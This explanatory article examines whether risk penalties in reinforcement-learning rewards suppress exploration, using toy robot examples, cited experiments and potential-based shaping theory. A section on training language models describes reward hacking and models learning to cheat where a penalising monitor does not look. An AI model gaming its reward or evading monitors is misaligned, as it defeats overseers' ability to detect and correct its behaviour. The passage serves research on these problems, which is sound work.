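# Does a risk penalty in the reward reduce exploration in reinforcement learning, and how to test it

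## Risk penalties, exploration and the claim to be tested

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. A robot that is still learning can wreck its own equipment, and a trading program can lose real money, so designers often subtract a risk penalty from the reward when the agent does something they judge dangerous. The penalty makes dangerous actions less attractive. But an agent learns what an action is worth by trying it, and the penalty may also discourage it from trying actions that would have turned out well. The claim to be tested is that a designer can add a risk penalty without reducing the agent's exploration.

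In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) listed "safe exploration" as one of five practical research problems. Their example was an office cleaning robot that should experiment with ways of mopping but not with putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet. They asked for exploratory moves whose harm does not outweigh the long-term value of exploring, which assumes that exploring has value and that this value may justify some harm.

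### A small navigation task

A delivery robot works in a warehouse with a floor of 30 square cells. It starts every attempt in the same cell and has to reach a certain shelf. Its state is the cell it stands in, and its actions are moves north, south, east or west. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. A policy can involve chance, such as going north seven times in ten and east otherwise. Each step earns a task reward, which is 10 for reaching the shelf and 0 otherwise. An episode is one attempt, which ends when the robot reaches the shelf or hits a time limit. A training run is the whole series of episodes in which one robot learns from scratch, and two runs with different random numbers can end in different policies.

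The usual formal model is the Markov decision process. *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues, 2023) defines it by four parts: the states, the actions, the reward function, and a transition function that gives the probability of reaching each state after an action. In the warehouse every move succeeds, but in an example from the survey article *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a delivery drone flies over a similar grid in a southwest wind, and the action "north" takes it one cell north with probability p and into a building with probability 1 − p.

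What the robot tries to maximise is the return, the sum of its rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, reaching the shelf on the fourth step is worth 10 × 0.9³, or 7.29.

Suppose the warehouse has three routes to the shelf. The shortest takes four steps, the second of which crosses the top of an open staircase. A long aisle well away from the stairs takes ten steps and has a return of 3.87. A side passage, which opens off the cell just before the staircase, takes six steps and has a return of 5.90. The robot knows none of these routes at the start of training. The staircase route is the best on the task reward alone.

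### Subtracting the risk

A risk penalty replaces the task reward r with the penalised reward

r' = r − λ·c

where c is the risk signal, a number that says how risky the step or outcome was, and λ is the penalty weight. With λ = 0 there is no penalty. Let c be 1 whenever the robot steps onto either of the two cells at the head of the stairs, and 0 elsewhere. The staircase route now returns 7.29 − 0.9λ. Once λ passes about 1.5 the side passage is better, and once it passes about 3.8 even the long aisle is better. At λ = 5 the staircase is down to 2.79, and a robot that knows its warehouse will take the passage. A robot that has never found the passage will take the long aisle and give up about a third of the return it could have had, without any gain in safety.

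Much depends on c, which designers get in several ways. The simplest is to write down a known cost beforehand, as with the staircase. Amodei and colleagues gave the example of a negative reward for knocking over a vase, but noted that an office contains many kinds of "vase" and nobody may be able to list them all.

They therefore looked at signals that need no list, and two of these bear directly on exploration. One is the distance between the present state and the initial state. They called penalizing this distance very naive, because the agent would resist every change to its surroundings, including changes made by other people. It would also discourage exploration, since states that are new to the agent will often be far from where it began. The other signal is empowerment, roughly how much the agent's possible actions can determine the state it ends up in. Amodei and colleagues noted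 that researchers often reward empowerment, and that agents trained on it alone do things like pick up keys. A risk penalty based on empowerment reverses its sign in the reward, so the conflict with exploration is built into the reward before training begins.

A learned predictor of harm is another source of c. The designer trains a second model on examples of bad outcomes and uses it to score each step or episode. The penalty is only as good as the predictor, which may well give an unfamiliar but harmless action a high harm score.

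The designer can instead define risk as the spread of returns. If the robot sometimes tumbles down the stairs and the episode ends there, the staircase route returns 7.29 on most attempts and 0 on the others, and a cautious designer may dislike that spread even if the average is good. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues describe a general objective, the expected return adjusted by a measure of risk, ω, with a weight β for how much the designer cares about risk. The measure may be the variance, or it may cover only the worst outcomes, as with conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average over the worst fraction of outcomes. Spread is a property of the whole return, so it is harder to divide into penalties for single steps than the staircase penalty is.

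Villalobos-Arias and colleagues reviewed 72 papers published between 2017 and 2022 and found no general definition of risk in the field. Two experiments on "a risk penalty" may therefore have very little in common, and a result about one kind of c should not be generalized to all of them.

Two well-known alternatives to a penalty are constraints and filters. Under a constraint, the agent maximises the task reward while keeping its expected total cost below a fixed limit. A filter, or shield, blocks dangerous actions. A penalty only reduces the reward, so the robot can still walk onto the stairs. Unless somebody has told it about c in advance, it has to walk there to learn that the penalty exists.

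### How agents explore

During training, an agent explores by trying actions and visiting states whose value it does not yet know. Exploitation means doing what already looks best. An agent that only exploits will stay with the first route that works.

The crudest way to explore is to act at random some of the time. The robot takes the move that looks best on most steps and a random move on the rest, perhaps one in ten. In a second family of methods, the policy assigns a probability to each move, and training gradually shifts probability towards the moves that have led to reward. Policy entropy measures how random the choice still is.

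With optimism, the robot assumes that any move it has not tried is worth a great deal, say the full 10, and each trial brings the estimate down towards the true value. The moves it has tried least therefore look most attractive, so it explores without choosing moves at random. Finally, designers can add an exploration bonus, an extra reward for reaching states that are new to the agent. The bonus usually shrinks as visits accumulate.

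Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-Aware Reward Shaping of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Autonomous Driving*, trained a simulated racing car with a reward that combined a bonus and penalties. Their default reward gave +1 for reaching an unvisited stretch, −600 for hitting an obstacle, −1 for a risky event such as running near the edge of the track, and −1 for every step. The reshaped version raised the bonus to +1.4 and the risk penalty to −200, which they call mild, though it is a third of the penalty for a crash. The step penalty was meant to push the car to look for new paths, so a negative reward can also be used to encourage exploration.

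The car became safer with one of the three learning algorithms that Wu and colleagues tried. Over 1,000 test episodes, the agent that learned by proximal policy optimisation, a common method that adjusts the policy directly, left the track 5 times under the reshaped reward and 721 times under the default one. A second agent hardly changed, from 771 to 769, and the third never left the track under either reward. But Wu and colleagues had raised the bonus and the penalty together, and had also lengthened the training episodes from 700 steps to 1,200. We therefore can't tell from their scores whether the penalty cut exploration and the bonus or the longer episodes restored it, or whether the penalty did not reduce exploration at all.

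Some contact with danger is part of learning. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues define an "exploration risk" as an outcome that is both unexplored and undesirable. An outcome is unexplored if the agent's confidence about that state and action is below a threshold k, and undesirable if its utility (the immediate reward plus the value of the state it leads to) is below a threshold u. Their example is a hole in the ground in a deterministic world. An agent may fall in if it doesn't know about the hole, but it can always walk round it once it does. This risk shrinks as the agent learns, unlike the risk from a slippery floor. A penalty that keeps the warehouse robot off the stairs after a few visits works as intended, but if it also keeps the robot away from the harmless cell next to the stairs, the robot loses access to the side passage.

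### What "preserved" can mean

A claim that a penalised robot explores as well as an unpenalised one could mean at least three things, and some of them can be true while others are false.

It could mean equal coverage of all states, so that both robots visit the same share of the 30 cells. Designers do not usually want this, because they added the penalty to reduce visits to the two stair cells. If the robot visits those cells as often as before, the penalty has failed. Coverage could still be equal when the penalty reduces visits, since a cell counts as covered after a single visit and a robot could enter each stair cell once and never return, although even one visit may be too many on a real staircase.

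Equal coverage of the acceptable states is a more sensible standard. It excludes the two stair cells and compares the robots on the other 28. Someone has to decide which states are acceptable, preferably before seeing the results. This is easy with a marked staircase but hard when c comes from a learned predictor. Coverage of the acceptable states may even rise while total coverage falls. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, blocking unsafe actions often lets an agent learn its best policy from less experience, especially where rewards are sparse, because the agent spends more of its time in safe states. The same article warns that a filter that overwrites the agent's chosen actions may slow exploration. Both remarks concern filters, and a penalty may behave differently because the agent first has to learn from it where the danger lies.

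The report could also mean an equal chance of finding the good solutions. For the warehouse, this is the share of training runs in which the robot discovers the side passage, with and without the penalty. Coverage is a poor substitute for this share. Suppose one penalised robot visits 25 of the 28 acceptable cells, missing the three that make up the passage, and another visits 20, including those three. The first covers 89% of the acceptable floor but ends up in the long aisle with a return of 3.87, while the second covers 71% and gets 5.90.

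This last meaning is closest to what a designer cares about, but "good" needs a careful definition. The staircase is the best solution by task reward alone, and an unpenalised robot may settle on it early and never try the passage. Counting the staircase as a good solution would make every effective penalty look like a loss of exploration. A fair test should therefore count a solution as good only if it scores well on the task and stays within the acceptable states.

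"Exploration" is also commonly used for a robot's task, such as mapping a building or searching it for survivors, and confusing the two meanings can spoil a comparison. Such a robot gets its task reward for coverage, and it continues to cover new buildings long after training has ended and its policy has stopped changing. If a penalty makes it map fewer rooms, it may have correctly learned that the remaining rooms are dangerous. Mapping fewer rooms lowers its task performance but doesn't show whether it tried enough things while it was learning. The two meanings overlap for the racing car. It keeps reaching unvisited stretches simply by driving along its track, so Wu and colleagues were rewarding it for doing its task as well as for exploring.

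### Penalties in the training of large models

Developers also train large language models with reinforcement learning. Here the state is the text so far, the action is the next piece of text, and an episode is one attempt at a task, which an automatic grader scores. The model explores by trying different ways to solve the task. Some of these ways earn a high score without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking.

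OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, offers early guidelines for frontier training and calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. According to The Indian Express, the guidelines include tuning graders to penalise models that try to exploit or hack their test environments. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) goes further, requiring stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and accepting that the company's requirements slow releases.

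Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, explain how a penalty of this sort works. A monitor, which may be another language model or a simple keyword detector, reads each attempt and flags the ones that look like cheating, and the flagged attempts lose reward. In the terms used above, c is the monitor's verdict. Monitors make mistakes, however, and a model that trains against one can learn to cheat where the monitor does not look. The accompanying paper, Cloud (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, reports this outcome in experiments on models of 135 million to 8 billion parameters, small by current standards. (The remedy it proposes drops the penalty and confines what the model learns from flagged attempts to a set of parameters that the developer later removes.)

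Those models still found rewarding behaviour that the monitor missed, so the penalty had not completely stopped their exploration. This does not show whether a penalised model still finds unusual honest solutions. A monitor that wrongly flags an unusual solution as a hack would penalise the attempts that a developer would most like to keep.

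## How a penalty on each step changes what the agent tries

A penalty on mistakes lowers an agent's reward most when it is new to a task and makes the most mistakes. Its early attempts at something difficult are clumsy and incur the penalty, so its estimate of the value of trying falls and it tries less often. With so little practice, it never acquires the skill that would have let it avoid the penalty. In the warehouse, the penalty changed which route was best, but this effect can occur even when the penalty leaves the best behaviour unchanged.

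### A crossing that takes practice

Suppose a robot stands at the edge of a rough stretch of floor. In each episode it either stays put, for a reward of 0, or tries to cross. A novice robot reaches the other side 2% of the time, for a reward of 1. It hits a hazard 50% of the time, and the other 48% of the time it stops halfway and gets no reward. A skilled robot always gets across without hitting a hazard.

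Now subtract λ whenever the robot hits a hazard. For the novice, an attempt is worth on average

0.02 × 1 − 0.5 × λ = 0.02 − 0.5λ

which drops below 0, the value of staying, once λ exceeds 0.04. A penalty worth 4% of the reward for success is enough to make crossing look like a mistake. The skilled robot never pays the penalty and earns 1 whatever λ is, so crossing remains the best policy throughout. A designer who checks only whether the penalty has changed the best policy will find nothing wrong with λ = 1.

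Suppose also that the robot stays a novice until it has made 200 attempts. It learns to cross only if it keeps trying for that long, which depends on how it picks its actions.

### How the attempts dry up

Take first a robot that adjusts its policy directly. A softmax policy turns numerical preferences into probabilities. Fix the preference for staying at 0 and call the preference for crossing θ. The probability of crossing is then

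p = e^θ / (1 + e^θ)

so θ = 0 means an even chance. In the simplest method of this kind, a crossing that earns the penalised reward R changes θ by α·R·(1 − p), where α is the step size. Staying earns 0 and changes nothing. Averaged over everything that can happen in an episode, the change is

average change in θ = α · p · (1 − p) · (0.02 − 0.5λ)

The sign of the last factor determines whether θ rises or falls. With λ = 1 that factor is −0.48, so θ falls. With α = 1 and an even chance of crossing, θ falls by 0.12 on average, which lowers p from 0.50 to 0.47. The factor p makes θ change more slowly when crossing is rare, because the robot learns about crossing only when it crosses. At p = 0.01, θ falls by less than 0.005 on average.

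The probability therefore never reaches zero, but a robot that follows the average update will cross only about 15 times in its first 1,000 episodes and about 5 times in the next 9,000, far short of 200 attempts. About a third of such robots will succeed at least once in 20 attempts, but that usually won't be enough to get them to 200, because a single success raises θ by at most 1 and hazards outnumber successes by 25 to 1. With λ = 0, the last factor is +0.02, p on average stays above a half, and the robot completes its 200 attempts within 400 episodes.

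Robots that explore by acting at random some of the time, at a rate ε, keep an estimate of what each action is worth. Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, presents a classroom tool built around the standard update for such estimates:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

Q(s,a) is the estimated value of action a in state s, and the bracket is the difference between what the robot has just found and what it expected. A crossing ends the episode, so the term for the next state s′ drops out. This example uses the tool's default step size, α = 0.3, and starts both estimates at 0. Higher starting values would keep the robot trying for longer. With λ = 1, one hazard lowers the estimate for crossing from 0 to −0.3, so the robot now prefers to stay. An uneventful attempt raises the estimate to −0.21, but no number of uneventful attempts can raise it above 0. That takes a success,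 and a novice succeeds once in fifty tries.

This robot still crosses when it randomly picks crossing. With ε = 0.1 and two actions, that happens in one episode in twenty, so the robot would reach 200 attempts after about 4,000 episodes. Random actions therefore keep the robot practising a skill that takes a single decision, but they help very little with a skill that takes several. If the crossing takes five steps and the robot has come to prefer turning back at each one, the chance of five crossing steps in a row is 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million.

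A robot that stays put for this reason behaves exactly like one that is right to stay put. Jueng's lesson illustrates this difficulty with an agent on a grid of 25 cells that earns 10 at a goal, loses 10 in a pit and loses 0.1 for each ordinary step. When students change the pit's reward to +5, the agent starts entering pits. The goal is still better, since the best route to it is worth 6.38 at the start and the nearest pit only about 4.00, so the agent hasn't explored enough. At +20 the agent behaves the same way, but the pit is now the best destination. Students can tell the two cases apart only by working out the best policy. By that test, the robot at the crossing has an exploration problem.

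### The MysteryPath experiment

*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, August 2026) reports this kind of freeze in trained neural networks. The experiment used a grid game called MysteryPath, in which an invisible path leads from a fixed starting tile to a visible goal. A step off the path counts as a fall and sends the agent back to the start. The path stays the same during an episode, so the agent can learn from its falls, but each new episode has a new path. Reaching the goal within 128 steps earns a reward of 1.

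They trained six network designs by proximal policy optimisation, the method that produced the safer racing car described earlier. Five designs keep some memory from step to step, and the sixth, a control, keeps none. Each design had ten seeds and 20 million training steps per setting. In the penalised version, each off-path step reduced the reward by 1/128 (about 0.008), so an agent could lose at most 1 in reward per episode.

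Malegaonkar and colleagues also ran both versions with two exploration bonuses. E3B gives a reward on every step, and a larger one for observations unlike earlier ones in the episode. NovelD gives a reward only when an observation is new to the episode and more novel than the previous one. The scores are the share of test episodes in which the agent reached the goal, averaged over the last fifth of the evaluations.

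| Network | No bonus, no penalty | No bonus, penalty | E3B, no penalty | E3B, penalty | NovelD, no penalty | NovelD, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| LSTM | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| RetNet | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
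| No memory | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Without a bonus, the penalty reduced every design's score to zero. The memory networks had scored only 0.14 to 0.20 before the penalty was added, but they had been learning something. Under the penalty, the median number of falls per episode dropped to zero and stayed there for the last 80% of training, and every episode ran to the 128-step limit. The agents still moved quite randomly, so their policy entropy stayed high, but they moved only over tiles they had already learned were safe.

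Adding an exploration bonus removed most of the drop in score that the penalty caused. RetNet and GatedDeltaNet then scored about as well with the penalty as without it. But with NovelD as the bonus, the penalty still lowered GRU's score from 0.18 to 0.13 and LSTM's from 0.19 to 0.13. Those drops are large compared with the spread between seeds, which was 0.01 to 0.02.

Malegaonkar and colleagues argue that the bonuses did not work simply by being larger than the penalty. Averaged over training, E3B's bonus per step was 2.6 times the penalty and NovelD's was only 0.3 times, yet GatedDeltaNet recovered equally well with either. This argument is weaker than it looks because NovelD concentrates its bonus on a few first visits. The bonus could be well above the penalty on steps where the agent tries a new tile and still average 0.3 times the penalty over all steps.

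They also describe the penalty as leaving the optimum unchanged, because an agent can avoid every fall. This holds only for an agent that already knows the path. The path is new in each episode, so a real agent has to find it partly by falling, but the total penalty for those falls is small. In the penalised runs with E3B, GatedDeltaNet fell about 7 times per episode and finished with a success rate of 0.63. Ignoring the discount, its return was 0.63 − 7/128, or about 0.58 per episode, against 0 for staying on safe tiles. So the frozen agents had a bad policy even under the penalised reward they were trained on.

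The rewards and penalties for crossing explain how they got there. An agent that reaches the goal in 1% of its episodes avoids a net loss of reward only if it falls no more than 1.3 times per episode. Malegaonkar and colleagues list falls for two designs, GRU and GatedDeltaNet. In the penalised runs that a bonus had rescued, both still fell between 6 and 14 times per episode after training. A beginner is unlikely to fall less often, so its attempts lose reward on average until its success rate has risen to several percent.

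Malegaonkar and colleagues report that no penalised run without a bonus ever reached the goal, whereas runs with a bonus first reached it between step 337 and step 9,376. They conclude that the frozen agents never found the reward, rather than finding it and failing to learn from it. The step counts are odd, however, because under the settings they list, training first updates the policy after 8,192 steps. Of the 12 first successes they report, 11 came earlier than that, when a bonus could not yet have changed the agent's behaviour. Perhaps the table counts steps in another unit. The falls and final scores are safer evidence, and they show the freeze clearly enough.

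Rewarding the safe option can also cause a freeze. In another version of the game, falls carried no penalty, but the agent earned a tiny reward, 0.1/128, each time it went back to a tile it already knew. Without a bonus, the memory networks scored between 0.02 and 0.07. The robot at the crossing would also freeze if it earned a reward of more than 0.02 for staying. The gap between the value of the attempt and the value of the safest alternative discourages the agent from trying, and a designer can create that gap by penalizing the attempt or by rewarding the alternative.

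These results may not carry over to other risk penalties. In MysteryPath the risk signal was exact, with 1 for a step off the path and 0 for any other step, so the penalty applied only to actual missteps and not to a learned estimate of risk. A learned predictor might make the freeze worse by penalizing the agent for approaching an unfamiliar tile, or it might miss many of the early falls and let the agent practice more. Malegaonkar and colleagues also tested only one penalty size and one learning algorithm, so their results don't show how small the penalty would have to be for the agent to still learn.

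### A second task that did not freeze

The same team added a similar penalty to a task called MemoryS13, and no scores collapsed. The agent starts near an object, such as a key or a ball, walks down a corridor, and at a junction has to pick the matching object out of two. Episodes last at most 845 steps, and each move subtracts 1/845 from the reward. The walk is unavoidable, so here the penalty does lower the best possible return a little. Without a bonus, GRU, LSTM and RetNet scored 0.49 to 0.50 both with and without the penalty, which is what guessing at the junction gives. With the penalty, GatedDeltaNet fell from 0.76 to 0.68 and Mamba-2 from 0.86 to 0.79, but their results varied so widely between seeds that neither drop is strong evidence that the penalty hurt.

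Malegaonkar and colleagues say the difference arises because MemoryS13 has no equivalent state where the agent can settle without penalty. However, their appendix describes an action called "done" as a "zero-cost sanctuary". An agent that kept choosing it could avoid penalties for the whole episode, much as the frozen agents did in MysteryPath.

An untrained agent's chance of success seems a better explanation. In MemoryS13, an agent that ignores the first object, walks to the junction and guesses will earn 1 half the time. If the walk takes 30 moves, the penalty subtracts about 0.04, so the attempt is worth about 0.46 on average. A blind attempt at MysteryPath almost never earns anything, so the penalty makes its expected return negative. This is an inference from the payoffs, and the two tasks differ in other ways, but it fits the scores, since agents stuck at 0.50 must have been walking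 to the junction and choosing. Agents may need a place to stay without penalty before they freeze, but having one was not enough to make them freeze in MemoryS13.

### A penalty that broadened exploration

Some penalties have the opposite effect. In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (October 2026), Dupty, Guo and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to do household chores in a text simulation called ALFWorld. A typical chore is to find a knife, clean it and put it somewhere. The model types a command and the simulation returns a line of text. Models trained this way often get stuck, repeating a command that has already failed or walking back and forth between the fridge and the microwave until they run out of steps.

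To remedy this, they subtract 1/40 of the reward for success whenever the model receives a reply identical to an earlier one in that episode. To isolate the penalty's effect, they trained one agent with it and one without it, keeping everything else the same, including the random seed and the order of the games. Each agent trained for 100 training steps of about 100 episodes each.

| During training | Step 50, no penalty | Step 50, penalty | Step 100, no penalty | Step 100, penalty |
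|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated observations | 66.1% | 51.5% | 56.9% | 40.7% |
| Distinct observations per episode | 14.7 | 21.6 | 15.1 | 18.8 |
| Distinct states visited so far | 50,400 | 65,700 | 84,900 | 116,000 |
| Episode length in steps | 44.8 | 44.8 | 38.5 | 35.2 |
| Success rate | 21.3% | 20.7% | 41.9% | 49.3% |

At step 50, the two agents succeeded about equally often and their episodes were equally long, but the penalised agent had seen 30% more states. Its wider exploration was therefore not just a by-product of being better at the task, and its advantage in success appeared only later. After step 100, Dupty and colleagues tested both agents in 128 episodes in rooms they had not trained in. The penalised agent visited 6.88 locations per episode, compared with 4.87 for the other agent. It found the object it needed 85.9% of the time, compared with 64.8%, and completed 52.3% of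 the chores, compared with 34.4%.

Each setting had only one training run, so the variation between runs with the same setting is unknown. Dupty and colleagues also report 94.0% success after 300 training steps, compared with 86.7% for another method, but that method uses a different learning algorithm, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the penalty.

Is this a counterexample to MysteryPath? It isn't, because the penalty does not measure risk. Suppose an episode contains L observations, of which N are distinct, and each repeat costs g. The total penalty is

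g · (L − N)

For an episode of a given length, the agent can reduce its total penalty only by seeing more distinct things, so the penalty is in effect an exploration bonus. Standing still, which carried no penalty in MysteryPath, is here about the most heavily penalized thing the agent can do. The racing car's step penalty relied on a similar idea.

Part of the penalty resembles a penalty for errors. ALFWorld returns the same reply to every impossible command, "Nothing happens." The first failure in an episode produces a new observation and isn't penalised. Every later failure repeats the reply and is penalised, even if the agent has never tried that command before. In rooms of the kind used in training, the penalised agent made 4.65 of these later errors per episode and the other agent made 9.87. An agent that avoided new commands for this reason could miss something useful. In ALFWorld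 the danger is small, because a failed command leaves the room unchanged and the agent can always open another cupboard without a penalty.

In MysteryPath, by contrast, the agent often learns where the path does not go by falling, and the penalty applied from the first fall onwards. A version closer to that of Dupty and colleagues would penalise the agent only for falling at a tile where it had already fallen in the same episode. This would discourage the same careless behaviour without penalising falls that give the agent new information. Malegaonkar and colleagues did not test this version.

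### Older work on the size of the penalty

Earlier research found that large penalties slow learning, but it did not measure exploration. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) tried penalties between 0 and 5 for stepping into lava on a small grid. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 for every step, and the environment replaced a quarter of its moves with random ones. The agent used the Q update given above, with ε = 0.1, over 10,000 episodes and 70 runs. It learned policies that ran into the lava when the penalty was small, and took longer to settle on a policy when the penalty was large.

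Reduced exploration could explain the slower learning, but there are other possible causes. On a slippery grid, even a careful agent sometimes lands in the lava, and the larger the penalty, the more visits it takes to average out these accidents. The agent also could not avoid every penalty by standing still, since that reduced its reward by 0.1 per step. That may be why the large penalties slowed learning but did not stop it.

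Nangue Tasse and colleagues also worked out how large a penalty has to be before the best policy is certain to be as safe as the environment allows. Their bound on the reward for an unsafe end state is

(R_min − R_max) · D / C

where R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest rewards, D is the longest expected time that any policy which eventually finishes takes to do so, and C measures how much the agent's choices affect whether it ends up safe. (If R_min is lower than this figure, it becomes the bound instead.) With rewards between −0.1 and 1, a D of 10 steps and full control (C = 1), the bound is −11. A penalty that guarantees a safe best policy may thus be many times the reward for success, whereas the robot at the crossing gave up at 0.04.

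The two figures measure different things. The bound concerns the best policy and doesn't guarantee that an agent will find it. It also has to hold for any task rewards within the range, so a particular task may need a much smaller penalty. Still, on some tasks, any penalty large enough to make the best policy safe may well also stop an unskilled agent from practising. The practical algorithm in *ROSARL* at least avoids imposing the full penalty at the outset, by starting with none and raising it as the agent's value estimates spread apart.

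*State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses constraints because a penalty does not guarantee safety. In its simulated robot tasks, the reward on each step is the distance the robot has moved closer to the goal, plus 1 if it arrives. Each hazard zone also has a hazard score, which is 0 at the edge and grows with depth. If a designer subtracted that score from the reward as a penalty, the robot should be less likely to freeze than the agent in MysteryPath, because it would be rewarded for moving in the right direction long before it could complete the task, and the penalty just inside a hazard's edge would be very small.

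### What decides the direction

How a penalty affects exploration depends mostly on what it penalises. A penalty for repetition lowers the reward for familiar behaviour and so pushes the agent towards new states. But a penalty for missteps falls mainly on what the agent does badly, which early in training is what it has not practised. If the agent also gets its information from missteps, as it does from falls in MysteryPath, the penalty directly discourages exploration.

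Whether that tax stops the agent depends on what else it can do. Charge the robot at the crossing an amount k for every episode in which it stays put. An attempt now looks better than staying as long as 0.02 − 0.5λ is greater than −k, or

λ < 0.04 + 2k

Removing the free option raises the largest penalty at which the robot still practises from 0.04 to 0.24 with k = 0.1, and to 1.04 with k = 0.5. But a novice robot hits a hazard on half its attempts, so it hits about 100 hazards in 200 attempts. That may not matter in a simulator, but on a real floor the designer may prefer a robot that never learns to cross.

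The faster the agent's skill grows, the sooner its attempts stop losing reward on average. If it succeeds with probability s and hits a hazard with probability h, an attempt has a higher expected reward than staying put only when s is greater than λh. With λ = 1, the robot must succeed more often than it hits something. Suppose it reached 30% successes and 20% hazards after ten attempts. A softmax robot following the average update would make those ten attempts in about 110 episodes. By then its probability of attempting to cross would have fallen to about 2%, but the update would have changed sign and the probability would start to rise. If the same improvement took 200 attempts, the robot would not make that many in 10,000 episodes. The penalty, the hazards and the skilled policy are the same in both cases, so knowing all three is not enough to predict whether the robot will learn to cross.

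## Why keeping the same best policy does not keep the same exploration

The robot at the crossing stopped practising even though crossing was the best policy at every penalty weight. A well-known theorem describes extra rewards that never change the best policy. It concerns what an agent should do once fully trained, so it doesn't guarantee that a risk penalty of this kind leaves exploration during training unchanged. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) separates the question of whether the best policy for the new reward is still best for the old one from the question of whether the new reward makes that policy easier to find. Researchers have firm answers to the first question under stated conditions, but they know much less about the second.

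### The theorem

Extra rewards can teach an agent the wrong behaviour. Bahrpeyma recalls a simulated cyclist from 1998 whose designers rewarded it for progress towards a goal. It learned to ride in circles and collect the reward repeatedly.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that rules this out. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds the following to the reward for each move from s to s′:

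F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential-based shaping. Without discounting, a cyclist that rides in a circle returns to its starting potential and so gains no net shaping reward.

To see why the best policy stays the same, take an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_N. The discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so these cancel. The same happens with every state in between, and only the two ends remain. If G is the return on the task reward, the shaped return is

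G′ = G + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The agent does not choose where it starts, so it cannot affect Φ(s₀). If the episode never ends, γᴺ shrinks to zero, and so does the term it multiplies, provided the potential is bounded, as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) points out. Every policy's return then changes by the same constant, so the best policy remains the best.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) adds a condition for episodes that do end. The potential must be set to zero in whatever state the episode ends, including any state the agent is in when time runs out. The paper gives an example with two end states. One gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the other gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. From a start with potential 0, the shaped rewards are 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ, so the agent prefers the end state with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99.

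Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of extra reward is certain to preserve the best policy if the designer knows nothing about the task's rewards and transitions.

### A risk penalty with a refund

This becomes a risk penalty when Φ(s) = −λ·risk(s). In the warehouse, risk(s) is 1 in the two stair cells and 0 everywhere else, and Φ = 0 wherever an episode ends. Stepping onto the stairs then adds 0.9 × (−λ) − 0 = −0.9λ to the reward, and stepping off adds 0 − (−λ) = +λ. The +λ comes one step later, so its discounted value at entry is 0.9λ, which exactly cancels the penalty.

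With λ = 5, the four steps of the staircase route earn 0, −4.5, +5 and +10. The return is

0.9 × (−4.5) + 0.81 × 5 + 0.729 × 10 = 7.29

which is what it was without a penalty. The staircase therefore remains the best route however large λ is. An ordinary penalty of λ·c makes the side passage the best route once λ passes about 1.5, and a designer who wants a safe robot needs exactly that change. The potential-based version may keep the robot off the stairs for part of its training, but if training succeeds, the robot will end up taking them. (It is still useful as a comparison arm in an experiment.)

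If a robot falls from a stair cell and the episode ends, the end state has a potential of zero, so the fall adds λ to its reward, just as a safe step off the stairs would. The designer could withhold this addition by giving that end state a potential of −λ. Every fall would then lower the return by γᴺλ, which is an ordinary penalty for falling and can change the best policy.

### Shaping as a change of starting values

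The refund cancels the charge in the total, but while the robot is learning, it experiences the charge first. In Q-learning, which uses the Q update given earlier, an agent that receives the shaping makes exactly the same updates as one that receives only the task reward but starts with Φ(s) added to each of its estimates (Wiewiora, 2003, *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*).

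A world with two states is enough to show this. State A is the floor in front of the stairs and state B is a stair cell. In A the robot can wait or move to B. In B it can move to the shelf for a reward of 10 or fall down the stairs for a reward of 0, and either ends the episode. Let λ = 5, γ = 0.9 and the step size α = 0.5. The first robot receives the shaping and starts all its estimates at 0. The second receives only the task reward, but starts its estimates in B at −5. Suppose both go from A to the shelf twice.

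| Move | Change in the estimate, both robots | New estimate, robot with shaping | New estimate, robot with lower start |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B, first trip | −2.25 | −2.25 | −2.25 |
| B to shelf, first trip | +7.50 | 7.50 | 2.50 |
| A to B, second trip | +2.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| B to shelf, second trip | +3.75 | 11.25 | 6.25 |

On the first move, the shaped robot receives −4.5. The other robot receives nothing, but it expects −5 from B, which is worth 0.9 × −5 = −4.5 in A. Their estimates in B always differ by the same 5 for both actions, so the robots rank the actions in the same order.

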